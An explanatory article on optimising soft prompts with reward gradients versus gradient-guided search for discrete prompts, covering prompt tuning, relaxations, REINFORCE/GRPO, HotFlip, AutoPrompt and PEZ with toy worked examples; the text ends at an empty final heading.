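# Soft prompts tuned by reward gradients compared with search for discrete prompts

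## What are soft prompts, discrete prompts and on-manifold constraints?

A prompt is the part of a language model's input that someone adds to steer the output without changing the model itself. It is usually text, such as an instruction, a few worked examples or a question. The model first converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, so an engineer with access to the model's internals can skip the text and supply vectors directly, with whatever values work best. Researchers call a prompt made of vocabulary items a discrete (or hard) prompt, and one made of free vectors a soft (or continuous) prompt.

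Optimising a soft prompt and optimising a discrete prompt are formally the same problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, define it as finding the prompt P that maximises the average of g(f(P(x)), y), where x is an input, f the model, y the right answer and g a measure of the output's quality. The two kinds differ in which prompts P can be. Discrete prompts are text, so there is a finite but enormous set of candidates, with no smooth route from one to the next. Soft prompts are vectors in a continuous space, which lets an optimiser follow gradients, but it may end up at inputs that no text could produce.

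### Tokens, embeddings and the frozen model

Language models operate on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single bytes. OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019 and used in several of the classic prompt experiments, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that frequent strings get their own tokens, rare ones are split into several, and any string can be encoded because the vocabulary includes single bytes.

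The size of the vocabulary is V. The embedding matrix E is a table with V rows and d columns, and row i is the vector that enters the network whenever token i occurs in the input. GPT-2 comes in four sizes. The 36-layer version, now called Large, has d = 1,280, so its embedding matrix holds about 64 million numbers. (Radford and colleagues list this model at 762 million parameters; later papers give 774 million.)

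A frozen model is one whose parameters, including E, stay fixed while the prompt changes. Freezing saves storage because one shared model serves every task. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) pointed out in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* that retraining T5-XXL, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, produces a new copy of all 11 billion for each task. A soft prompt of five vectors adds 20,480 numbers per task.

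Tuning also needs a scorer, which supplies the number to maximise. In sentiment classification, the scorer can be the frozen model itself, and the score is the probability it gives to the correct label. The scorer can also be a separate network, such as a classifier that detects polite text or a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response. For image generator prompts, it can be a model such as CLIP, which measures how well a text matches a picture. These separate networks make errors, and optimising hard for their scores will also favour prompts that score highly because of those errors.

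### From rows of a table to any matrix

*Prompt Waywardness* (Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) defines both kinds of prompt. A discrete prompt of length L is a sequence of L one-hot vectors, each with V entries that are all 0 except for a single 1 marking the token. Multiplying this L × V array by the embedding matrix E selects L rows of E, so the network receives an L × d matrix. A soft prompt is any L × d matrix of real numbers. Lester and colleagues put it in front of the embedded input, and the network processes the combined matrix in the same way whether or not its rows come from E.

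GPT-2 Large has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are 50,257⁵, or about 3.2 × 10²³, discrete prompts of five tokens. Scoring all of them at a million per second would take about ten billion years. A soft prompt of the same length consists of five vectors of 1,280 numbers each, which gives 6,400 numbers that can vary freely. The discrete prompts are isolated points in this 6,400-dimensional space.

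By definition, every discrete prompt is also a soft prompt, so the best soft prompt of a given length scores at least as high as the best discrete prompt of that length, provided that the optimiser finds it and that the score is the one it maximised. This guarantee does not hold on new inputs, with another scorer or in another model.

The usual way to turn soft vectors back into words is nearest-token projection, which replaces each vector with the closest row of E. Khashabi and colleagues define the closest row as the one with the highest dot product, while Lester and colleagues use cosine distance. Either definition divides the space into regions, and every vector in a region maps to the same token. Each region contains infinitely many vectors, and the model may respond to them very differently.

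Transfer means using a prompt with a model or scorer that was not used to tune it. This is easy to try with a text prompt, which can be pasted in. A soft prompt for GPT-2 Large consists of vectors with 1,280 entries, so it does not fit T5-XXL, whose vectors have 4,096. Equal width does not solve the problem, because models also differ in how they represent things within that space, as Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) observe in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*.

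### Pathwise and score-function gradients

There are too many possible prompts to try one at a time, so many methods use a gradient. For the five-vector soft prompt, the gradient is a list of 6,400 slopes, each giving the change in the score per small change in one of the prompt's numbers. Backpropagation computes the pathwise gradient by applying the chain rule from the score back through the scorer and the frozen model to the prompt. The term "pathwise" applies to a more general setting that includes randomness. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, write a random draw x as a function g(ε, θ) of some noise ε and adjustable parameters θ, so that the score f(x) can be differentiated through x with respect to θ. Without the noise, this is plain backpropagation. The method needs usable derivatives at every step between θ and the score.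 When these exist, a single sample often gives a good estimate, but *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2015) notes that the estimate becomes very noisy if the score changes sharply and irregularly, as it does over long time series in which small changes grow large.

Gradients cannot directly tune a discrete prompt, because a derivative describes how the score responds as the change in the input shrinks to zero, and a token cannot change by a little. Token 3,001 may have nothing to do with token 3,000, and no token lies between them. Projecting a soft vector onto its nearest token does not help, because the result stays constant while the vector moves within a region and jumps at the border, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. The network accepts any vector as input, so one can still compute the slope of the score at a token's embedding,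 and some search methods use that slope as a hint. But it holds only for a tiny step, to a vector that belongs to no token, and the other rows of E are some distance away.

*Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (He and Wu, 2026) proves more generally that, for common discrete variables, no pathwise estimator is exact for every differentiable function. Two popular workarounds introduce bias. The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice but substitutes a made-up smooth derivative for the missing one, and Gumbel-Softmax replaces the choice with a weighted mixture of the options. The paper's own estimator is exact for polynomials up to a chosen degree.

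The score-function gradient gets around the obstacle by adjusting probabilities instead of words. Let a distribution p(x; θ) generate prompts x, and let f(x) be the score of each. The average score is then a smooth function of θ even though every x is discrete, and Mohamed and colleagues derive its gradient as

∇θ E[f(x)] = E[f(x) ∇θ log p(x; θ)].

In practice one samples some prompts, scores them and raises the probability of those that scored well. (The "score function" in the name is the statisticians' term for ∇θ log p and is unrelated to the scorer.) Reinforcement-learning researchers call the method REINFORCE. It uses only the final score f(x), so the scorer can be a black box.

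The gradient estimates are noisy. Suppose prompt a scores 10, prompt b scores 9, and a logistic function of θ currently gives each a probability of one half. The true gradient is 0.25, but sampling a gives an estimate of +5 and sampling b gives −4.5, so only the average over many samples approaches the true value. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from the scores leaves that average unchanged and can reduce the noise. In this example, a baseline of 9.5 makes either sample give exactly 0.25. Real prompts have tens of thousands of options at each position, so a baseline does not remove all the noise, and Mohamed and colleagues show that the variance can grow with the number of dimensions.

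### Three levels of "on-manifold"

An on-manifold constraint requires a prompt to resemble the model's training data. People use the phrase for at least three requirements, and a prompt can meet one while failing another.

The real-token constraint requires every vector in the prompt to be a row of the embedding table E. A prompt either meets this constraint or doesn't, and anyone with the table can check. A freely tuned soft prompt would meet it only by coincidence.

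At the level of fluent text, the tokens must also form a probable sequence. A language model calculates the probability of a text by multiplying together the probability of each token given all the earlier ones. Perplexity converts this product into an average per word or token (the exponential of the average negative log-probability), and it is low for fluent text. Radford and colleagues report a perplexity of about 22 for GPT-2 Large on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. This is as uncertain as choosing among 22 equally likely words at each step. Spreading the probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257 per token. With 22 options at each of five positions, about five million of the 3.2 × 10²³ possible prompts would remain, though this is a very crude estimate because opening words are harder to predict than later ones. Fluency is a matter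 of degree, so it is often encouraged with a fluency penalty, a term in the objective that lowers the score of improbable text.

A model's training data does not always look like fluent English. Lester and colleagues noted that T5.1.1, the version of T5 they used, had been trained only on passages with gaps, each marked by a special sentinel token, and never on natural text without those markers. They trained it further on plain text before tuning most of their prompts.

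At the level of activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes, the constraint requires a prompt to cause activations like those that ordinary text causes. Checking this requires choosing a layer, a sample of ordinary text and a measure of distance, and different choices can give different results. Whether a prompt's vectors belong to E does not determine whether it meets this constraint. A soft vector halfway between the embeddings of two near-synonyms is no token's embedding but may well produce typical activations, while a string of real tokens in an order that no writer would use may produce unusual ones.

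The distinction between real tokens and fluent text matters most in practice when a prompt is gibberish. PEZ, a search method from Wen and colleagues, always produces a final prompt made of real tokens. The prompts it found for an image generator mixed informative words such as "milkyway" and "campfire" with emojis and strings that are not words. Every vector in such a prompt is a row of E, so the prompt meets the real-token constraint but not the fluent-text one. Reinforcement learning also produces similar gibberish.

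The word "manifold" is itself used loosely. In geometry, a manifold is a space that looks flat from close up and has the same number of dimensions throughout, like the surface of a sphere. A vocabulary is a finite set of points, which technically counts as a manifold of dimension zero, but an optimiser cannot move smoothly between isolated points. The points could still lie on some smooth surface. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested this in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* for GPT-2 and three models of about 7 billion parameters, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia. They measured how the number of other tokens within a given distance of each token rises as that distance grows. On a smooth surface, the count rises as a power of the distance, and the power is the surface's dimension, so an abrupt change in the power is evidence against smoothness. All four embedding tables failed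 the test at some of their tokens. Robinson and colleagues interpret this to mean that, near those tokens, the surface either is not a manifold or bends very sharply. In work on prompts, the safest reading of "on-manifold" is "like the training data", at whichever of the levels the writer has in mind.

### A better-steered model or a fooled scorer?

A soft prompt may outscore every discrete prompt of its length because free vectors carry more usable information than words, which helps the frozen model do the task better. Or the tuning may have found inputs that raise the score without improving the output.

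A result in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (Nordby, 2025) fits the first account. Nordby tuned soft prompts to make Pythia models repeat a given string. In the 410-million-parameter model, the prediction error (cross-entropy loss) on one-token strings was 19.8 without a prompt, 0.158 with a single soft vector and 0.0003 with four. The scorer here is the probability of the correct next token, which is hard to game because a model that puts nearly all its probability on that token is repeating the string. Nordby's explanation is that ordinary embeddings serve general prediction, whereas tuned vectors use the model's mechanisms for one task as densely as they can.

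The image experiments by Wen and colleagues look more like the second. They used CLIP to tune eight soft vectors to match a target picture, then passed the result to Stable Diffusion, an image generator with the same text encoder. A larger CLIP model, not used in the tuning, compared the generated pictures with the targets. On pictures from the LAION dataset, the soft prompts reached a similarity of 0.408, against 0.697 for eight real tokens found by PEZ. This may be partly because the generator was trained on encodings of real text. Still, whatever match the tuning achieved by CLIP's measure did not carry over to the generated pictures. A high score off the manifold could therefore mean either that the prompt steers the model better or that it exploits errors in the scorer.

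## How does the gradient of a reward reach a soft prompt?

Whether tuning improves a model's output or exploits a scorer's errors depends partly on what lies between the prompt and the score. In prompt tuning, the standard way to train a soft prompt, only the frozen model lies between them, and the score is the probability it assigns to a known correct answer. A separate reward model can either take the soft vectors as its own input or score the text that a generator produces from them.

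### Prompt tuning step by step

Lester and colleagues introduced prompt tuning in 2021 with T5 models. The engineer first chooses how many vectors to use, m, and their starting values. Together the vectors form the matrix P. Lester and colleagues tried random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, the embeddings of common tokens, and the embeddings of the task's class labels. In smaller models the labels worked best and random numbers worst, but at 11 billion parameters the choice made no difference.

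In each training step, P goes in front of the embedded input X, and the frozen network turns the combined matrix [P; X] into a probability for every possible next token. The score is the log-probability of the correct answer y, summed over its tokens:

s(P) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | [P; X], y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

For a network that is a stack of K layers, with h₀ = [P; X] and hₖ = Fₖ(hₖ₋₁; θₖ), the chain rule gives

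∂s/∂P = (∂s/∂h_K) (∂h_K/∂h_K₋₁) … (∂h₁/∂h₀) (∂h₀/∂P).

The frozen weights θₖ are constants in these factors. Freezing stops the optimiser from changing them, but the gradient still passes through. The last factor keeps the part of the derivative for P and drops the part for X, so the update P ← P + η ∂s/∂P, where η is the step size, changes only the prompt.

Lester and colleagues used a step size of 0.3, compared with 0.001 for retraining the whole model, and used an optimiser that rescales each step. They ran 30,000 steps of 32 examples each and kept the version that did best on development data. Their default prompt had 100 vectors. Longer prompts take more compute to use because, as *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) points out, soft prompts add overhead every time the model runs.

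The method has changed little since. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) used it to make Qwen 3.5 and Llama 3 models of 0.8 to 9 billion parameters rate chatbot replies as people do. They put 32 vectors in front of a written rubric and trained these vectors in three passes over 9,615 replies that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The answer y was the rounded average human rating. Agreement with people rose for all 12 combinations of model and rating scale. For the smallest Qwen model's bias ratings, it rose from −0.76 to 0.75, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

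These gains look larger than they are because the untuned Qwen models gave nearly every reply one of the lowest scores, and because Janusko and colleagues report whichever of two starting points did better on the test set. Written instructions alone could also correct much of the poor scoring. A longer guideline raised the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model's agreement on toxicity from −0.40 to 0.76.

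Some methods compute P from other parameters, which adds a factor to the chain of derivatives. *DisCup* (2022) passes the prompt vectors through a small recurrent network and trains that network's weights instead. The network was meant to stabilise training and keep the vectors close to natural language, but it can still output vectors that match no token.

### When the scorer takes the soft vectors as input

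A reward model is usually a language model with an output layer that produces one number. It begins by looking up embeddings, so an engineer can skip the lookup and pass it soft vectors directly. Every step from those vectors to the reward then has a derivative, so the gradient is ∂R/∂P, where R is the reward and P is the soft prompt.

Soft vectors pose a difficulty because the reward model received only rows of its embedding matrix during training. In *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment*, Tejaswi, Rout and colleagues (2026) call the distance from a soft vector to the nearest token's embedding the "vocabulary error". They assume that the reward becomes less reliable as this distance grows. As support, they cite earlier methods that fed soft mixtures of tokens to reward models. Those methods still helped but did less well.

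A vocabulary of three tokens is enough to show what can go wrong. The token embeddings are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.5, −0.5), and a one-vector prompt (x, y) has the score s = 4xy. C is the best discrete prompt because it scores 1, while A and B score 0.

The gradient of s is (4y, 4x). Starting from A, it is (0, 4), and a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.4), which scores 1.6 and already beats every token. The next step leads to (1.16, 0.8), with a score of about 3.7, and a third to (1.48, 1.264), with a score of about 7.5. The nearest token to this last vector is still A, whether one uses straight-line distance, dot product or cosine. Projecting the prompt back to a token therefore returns the starting point and a score of 0. (Measured cases of this come in a later section.)

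More steps would not help, because they would move the soft prompt further from C. The score grows without limit as x and y increase together, so there is no best soft prompt. On the straight line from A to C, the score first falls to a low of −1/3, so gradient ascent will not follow that line. Starting from C works better, because one step leads to (−0.7, −0.7), which scores 1.96 and projects back to C.

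If the scorer learned from the three tokens alone, we can't tell from its training data whether the score of 7.5 is right. The function (1 − x − y)/2 fits the same data perfectly, giving 0, 0 and 1 at A, B and C, but it gives about −0.87 at (1.48, 1.264). Real reward models learn from far more than three points, but their training inputs also consist entirely of token embeddings.

Prompt tuning also gives the model vectors that match no token, but the probability of a correct answer is hard to game, as in Nordby's repetition test. A reward model instead predicts how people would rate a text, and a soft vector doesn't correspond to any text they could rate.

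### When the vectors steer a generator

If the soft prompt P goes to a generator instead of the reward model, the generator samples text one token at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. The sampled tokens are discrete, so the gradient cannot pass back through them to P.

The engineer can avoid sampling by scoring known answers, as prompt tuning does. This method needs examples of the desired text but not necessarily a reward. Nordby trained soft prompts to continue recorded chess games, using a small network that turned the players' skill ratings into the prompt's vectors. Entering a high rating should prompt the model to play strong moves. In a route-finding task, the inputs were the numbers of wasted and illegal moves, so setting both to zero is meant to produce an efficient route. In both tasks, information about outcomes enters through the prompt, and the score is still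 the probability of a known text.

### Replacing the sampled text with a relaxation

A relaxation makes the output differentiable by replacing each sampled token with a weighted mixture of tokens. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used a relaxation to pass a classifier's gradient back to a soft prompt of 30 vectors for GPT-2 Large. The classifier, a smaller GPT-2 model, detected a style such as positive sentiment or formality.

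At step t the generator outputs a vector oₜ with one number per token in the vocabulary. Ajwani and colleagues divide it by a small number τ, called the temperature, and apply the softmax function, which turns the result into weights that sum to 1:

vₜ = softmax(oₜ/τ).

At a low temperature, almost all the weight falls on one token. Multiplying vₜ by the generator's embedding matrix gives the generator's next input, and multiplying it by the classifier's gives the classifier's input. Every operation from P to the classifier's loss is now differentiable. Both models must share a vocabulary, because the same weights multiply both matrices.

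The classifier still receives mixtures, and its scores for them can be misleading. With the three tokens above as possible outputs, an equal mixture of A and B gives the vector (0.5, 0.5), which scores 1, the same as C. But a generator that splits its probability between A and B would write only tokens that score 0. Lowering the temperature brings the mixture closer to a single token, but it also makes the output's derivatives close to zero except near a tie between tokens.

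Ajwani and colleagues found that the prompts soon produced incoherent text that the classifier still scored highly. They added a fluency loss, which penalises next-token probabilities that differ from those the generator gives without the prompt. This constrains the output but not the prompt's vectors. On movie-review sentiment, a separate classifier detected the desired style in 29% of texts without a prompt, 35% with a prompt tuned on the original classifier alone, and 61% with the fluency loss added. Adding the loss also reduced perplexity from 60 to 25. Both measures improved on the other three datasets too. The test sets had only 64 sentence openings, so the exact percentages are rough, but the pattern suggests that the unconstrained prompts had been exploiting the classifier they were tuned on.

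Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) had earlier encountered the same problem without a soft prompt. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, they used an attribute classifier's gradient to change the activations that GPT-2 Medium stores for the preceding text. They took 3 to 10 gradient steps for every new token, so the result steered a single passage and left no reusable prompt. Without constraints, the method quickly produced what they call "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", and they too added a penalty for departing from the unmodified model's predictions.

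Newer methods try to give the scorer more realistic inputs. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Gumbel-Softmax to carry a judge model's gradient back to a generator's weights. Gumbel-Softmax adds random noise before the softmax so that the softmax's outputs imitate a random draw. The two models have different vocabularies, so the method also needs a matrix that maps one vocabulary onto the other.

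Tejaswi and colleagues worked with diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens in parallel, and adjusted the output probabilities instead of a prompt. They compared mixtures with the straight-through estimator, which here gives the reward model a real sampled token but sends the gradient back through the mixture. This removes the vocabulary error but introduces a mismatch, because the reward model computes the gradient at the token and the optimiser applies it at the mixture. Both errors grow as the generator becomes less certain. Their method gives the reward model a blend, w × token + (1 − w) × mixture, where w is the generator's uncertainty scaled to run from 0 to 1. Training a model on text produced with reward gradients gave a 70% relative improvement over a reinforcement-learning method that used only the reward's value, which is some evidence that the gradient is useful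 even when it is biased.

### Estimating the gradient from rewards alone

The score-function gradient needs no derivative of the reward. When tuning a soft prompt, whose adjustable numbers are P, the samples are answers instead of prompts. An answer y to the input x, with reward R(x, y), adds R(x, y) ∇ₚ log p(y | P, x) to the gradient estimate.

Backpropagation still runs through the frozen generator, because the log-probability of an answer the generator has already written is a smooth function of the soft prompt P. It skips only the scorer, whose reward weights the update, as *REAL* (2026) describes for language models in general. A program that checks answers can therefore supply the reward.

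Xu, Chen and Chen (2026), in *How You Begin is How You Reason*, trained soft prompts this way on 7,500 mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. They had GPT-5.4 write prompts describing different problem-solving strategies, such as algebraic derivation or splitting a problem into cases, and started the soft prompts from the embeddings of these texts. For each problem, they gave a frozen Qwen model two soft prompts in turn and sampled four answers with each.

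Xu and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which weights each answer in a group of four by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, it gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so the update makes the correct one more likely. If all four are wrong, their rewards are equal and the group provides no signal. Xu and colleagues also added a small bonus for answers that a classifier could trace to the soft prompt that produced them, which keeps the two prompts from becoming copies of each other.

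The table gives average accuracy in per cent over four attempts on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Frozen model | No added prompt | Starting texts | Soft prompts, GRPO | Soft prompts, GRPO and bonus | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.4 | 56.9 | 66.9 | 67.4 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.7 | 53.5 | 72.0 | 76.1 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.4 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 64.2 | 77.0 |

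The tuned vectors beat the texts they started from on all three models, but training all the weights did better still and cost three to six times as much as tuning the soft prompts with the bonus. Xu and colleagues write that GRPO raised the smallest model's success rate on AMC competition problems from 46.0% to 69.2%, but their table shows a drop, from 68.2% for the untuned model to 46.0% for the fully trained one.

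They also trained soft prompts for the smallest model on worked solutions, as in ordinary prompt tuning. With these prompts, the model scored 28.5% on the harder MATH-500 problems, below the untuned model's 32.9%. A single soft prompt trained with rewards and the bonus reached 40.3%. Prompt tuning trains the prompt to make the model reproduce one particular solution, whereas the reward here is given for any solution that reaches the right answer.

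### Soft or discrete, with or without the reward's gradient

Methods for finding discrete prompts can also use a scoring model's gradient or work without it. PEZ, the search method from Wen and colleagues, follows CLIP's gradient to find real tokens. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses a reward model's gradient to choose tokens that steer a response as the language model writes it. Align-Pro, which the survey *RLHF* (2025) describes, works without the reward model's gradient by using reinforcement learning to train a small model that rewrites each user's prompt before a frozen model receives it.

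| | Gradient of the score used | Only the score's value used |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft prompt** | Prompt tuning on label probabilities (Lester and colleagues); classifier gradient through relaxed text (Ajwani and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning from checked answers (Xu and colleagues) |
| **Discrete prompt or inserted tokens** | Gradient-guided choice of tokens (PEZ; *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment*) | Prompt rewriter trained by reinforcement learning (Align-Pro) |

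## How can gradients guide a search over real words?

A discrete prompt can change only by replacing one token with another. HotFlip, AutoPrompt, projected gradient and PEZ all use the gradient of the score at the current tokens to choose the replacement. AutoPrompt also runs the model on several candidates to see which scores best, while the other three rely on the gradient alone.

### Estimating the gain from a swap

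*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) looked for typing errors that would make a news classifier mislabel an article. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in an article about the South African township of Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%). Testing each possible character change would take a separate run of the classifier, so HotFlip estimated the effects of all of them from a single gradient.

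The same estimate works for tokens. Suppose a prompt has token u at some position, and g is the gradient of the score with respect to the vector at that position. If the score were a straight-line function of the vector, replacing u by v would change it by exactly

(E_v − E_u) · g,

where E_u and E_v are the two tokens' rows in the embedding matrix. One forward pass (running the model on the input) and one backward pass (backpropagation) give g for every position. Multiplying g by the whole embedding matrix then gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary.

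Ebrahimi and colleagues wrote the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors, as the slope for v's entry minus the slope for u's. This equals the embedding form because a one-hot vector enters the network only through its product with E. The 2026 paper *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* uses the embedding form to swap tokens in a model's written reasoning so that the text becomes less useful for training another model.

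HotFlip makes the swap with the largest estimated increase in loss. To make several swaps, it keeps the b most promising sequences of swaps and computes a new gradient after each swap. For r swaps, this takes about b × r forward passes and the same number of backward passes. Testing every possible swap exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

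AutoPrompt uses the estimate only to draw up a shortlist. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, put a few "trigger" tokens between a film review and a blank, and a frozen BERT or RoBERTa model filled in the blank. The triggers were the same for every review. The score was the log-probability that the blank received one of several words standing for the correct label, such as "marvelous" for a positive review. Each step has three parts:

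1. Compute the gradient g at one trigger position, using a batch of training examples.
2. Rank every token v by E_v · g and keep the top k. (The term E_u · g is the same for every v, so leaving it out does not change the ranking.)
3. Put each of the k candidates into the prompt, run the model on a second batch, and keep the candidate with the highest score.

Shin and colleagues tried k = 10 and k = 100 for sentiment. They measured the prompt on held-out development data after each step and kept the best one from the whole search. For the 355-million-parameter RoBERTa model, the best triggers were "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", which gave 91% accuracy on the test reviews.

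The three-token example from the previous section shows why the third part matters. The tokens are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.5, −0.5), and the score is s = 4xy. At A the gradient is (0, 4).

| Swap | Estimated gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | (−1, 1) · (0, 4) = +4 | 0 |
| A to C | (−1.5, −0.5) · (0, 4) = −2 | +1 |

The estimates rank the two swaps in the wrong order. HotFlip would move to B and gain nothing. At B the estimates are +4 for A and −2 for C, so it would then move back to A. AutoPrompt with k = 1 would test only B and also miss C. With k = 2 it tests both candidates, finds C, and stays there because both swaps away from C lower the score.

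A gradient is exact at the point where it is computed. Moving a thousandth of the way from A to B raises the score by 0.003996, and the gradient at A predicts 0.004. But the score peaks at 1 halfway to B and falls back to 0 at B. Between A and C, the score dips before it rises, so the gradient at A predicts a loss even though C scores higher. A gradient may therefore mislead about a jump to another token, because it contains no information about how the score curves along the way.

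### Projecting after every step

Another approach treats the prompt as soft for one step at a time. Plain projected gradient moves all the vectors in the prompt P along the gradient, then replaces each with the nearest token's embedding:

P ← Proj_E[P + η ∇s(P)],

where η is the step size and Proj_E is nearest-token projection. Wen and colleagues compared PEZ with this method under the name "AutoPrompt SGD". The name is confusing because the method tests no candidates, so results with that label do not describe the algorithm of Shin and colleagues.

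With small steps, the prompt gets stuck. From A, a step of size 0.1 leads to (1, 0.4). The nearest token is still A, so the projection returns the prompt to (1, 0). Every later step starts from the same point with the same gradient, so it has the same result.

A little algebra shows how large a step has to be. When "nearest" means straight-line distance, v is closer than u to the vector after the step only if

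(E_v − E_u) · g > ‖E_v − E_u‖² / (2η).

The left side is HotFlip's estimate, and the right side is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the tokens and shrinks as the step gets larger. Projected gradient picks the token with the best estimated gain after subtracting this penalty. With a very large step, it picks the same token as HotFlip at each position but changes all positions at once.

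For the swap from A to B, the estimated gain is 4 and the squared distance is 2, so the prompt moves to B when the step size exceeds 0.25. The next step moves it back to A. No step size moves the prompt from A to C, because the estimated gain for C is negative.

Wen and colleagues encountered the same problem with real models. They report that the prompt can get stuck when the nearest tokens are far away and the step size is poorly chosen, and that the step sizes that work vary a lot between models. In their classification experiments, they tried step sizes of 1, 3 and 10 for projected gradient and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for PEZ.

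### PEZ and binary networks

PEZ saves the small movements that projected gradient throws away. It keeps a continuous copy of the prompt, P, which starts at the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens. Each step is

P′ = Proj_E(P)
g = ∇s(P′)
P ← P + ηg.

The optimiser changes only P, which accumulates the gradients from every step. The model receives P′, which consists entirely of real tokens. After the last step, PEZ projects P once more and returns the resulting tokens. Unlike a tuned soft prompt, P never enters the scorer, so PEZ cannot gain from the way the scorer rates vectors between tokens.

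Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on neural networks with binary weights. In *BinaryConnect*, Courbariaux, Bengio and David (2015) trained image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, which would let hardware replace most multiplications with additions. Training normally makes many tiny changes to each weight. If a weight is at +1 and each update subtracts 0.01, rounding after every update always returns it to +1. BinaryConnect instead subtracts from a real-valued copy of the weight. The copy falls below zero after 101 updates, and the binary weight then flips to −1. The forward and backward passes both use the binary weights, just as PEZ uses P′ for both.

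Li, De and colleagues (2017), in *Training Quantized Nets*, set out the two rules for reducing a loss f, with step size α and a rounding function Q:

- rounding after each step: w ← Q(w − α∇f(w))
- BinaryConnect: w ← w − α∇f(Q(w))

The two rules differ only in where the rounding happens, as do projected gradient and PEZ. Li, De and colleagues note that the first rule, which rounds after each update, may leave weights at their starting values forever. In *Direct Quantized Training of Language Models with Stochastic Rounding* (2024), training a language model with 130 million parameters and three possible values per weight failed to converge with plain rounding after each update, but worked with randomised (stochastic) rounding. Randomised rounding moves a weight up or down with probabilities that make the average result equal the unrounded value, so small updates sometimes take effect. Nearest-token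 projection corresponds to plain rounding because it involves no chance, although Wen and colleagues call repeated projection "stochastic rounding".

The theory behind BinaryConnect gives PEZ less support than the analogy suggests. Li, De and colleagues proved that BinaryConnect gets close to the best solution when the loss is convex, with a single valley. A prompt's score in a language model does not have this simple shape. Their proof also concerns the real-valued copy of the weights, and the rounded weights may never settle. If the copy of a binary weight settles near zero, a tiny change can flip the weight. Courbariaux and colleagues saw the copies of some weights in a network's first layer stay near zero.

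A binary weight has only one alternative, so repeated updates away from its current value must lead to it, whereas a token in GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,256 alternatives, and repeated updates lead to the token whose region comes next in that direction. BinaryConnect also clips its continuous copy of the weights to the range from −1 to 1 so that it cannot drift far past the values it can round to, while the PEZ algorithm does no clipping.

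Both problems appear when PEZ runs on the three tokens, starting from A with a step size of 0.1.

| Updates made | Continuous copy P | Nearest token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | A |
| 1 | (1, 0.4) | A |
| 2 | (1, 0.8) | A |
| 3 | (1, 1.2) | B |
| 4 | (1.4, 1.2) | A |
| 5 | (1.4, 1.6) | B |
| 6 | (1.8, 1.6) | A |

PEZ stays at A for two updates and leaves on the third, which projected gradient could not do with steps of this size. But the gradient at A points towards B's side and the gradient at B points back, so the prompt then alternates between A and B. Meanwhile the copy drifts further from C, the best token, and PEZ never reaches it. A smaller step only delays the alternation. If PEZ starts at C, it stays there, so with random starts it finds the best token one time in three.

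### The cost of checking

The table compares one step of each method for a five-token prompt drawn from GPT-2's vocabulary. A forward pass here means one run of the model over a batch of examples. The first row covers swaps at all five positions, while AutoPrompt tests candidates at only one position.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes | Tests the new tokens first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring every single swap | 251,280 | 0 | Yes |
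| HotFlip | 1 | 1 | No |
| AutoPrompt, k = 100 | 101 | 1 | Yes |
| Projected gradient | 1 | 1 | No |
| PEZ | 1 | 1 | No |

Wen and colleagues ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image prompt. AutoPrompt with 100 candidates would use that many forward passes in about 30 steps. Shin and colleagues spent two days on eight graphics cards of the time running the full AutoPrompt search for sentiment prompts, which covered many combinations of settings. A PEZ run on a handful of news articles took about five minutes. The tasks and hardware differ too much for a direct comparison, but the extra passes explain why researchers wanted a method that avoids them.

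Testing only the best candidate takes little compute, but it does not seem to be a good compromise. Wen and colleagues found that projected gradient did better than AutoPrompt with k = 1 on film reviews, so they used projected gradient as their baseline.

PEZ does not check its prompts within each step, so it helps to test them periodically and keep the best. In their classification experiments, Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on held-out examples every 100 steps. Such checks would not have helped in the three-token example, where PEZ never visits C.

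### How good is the estimate in a real model?

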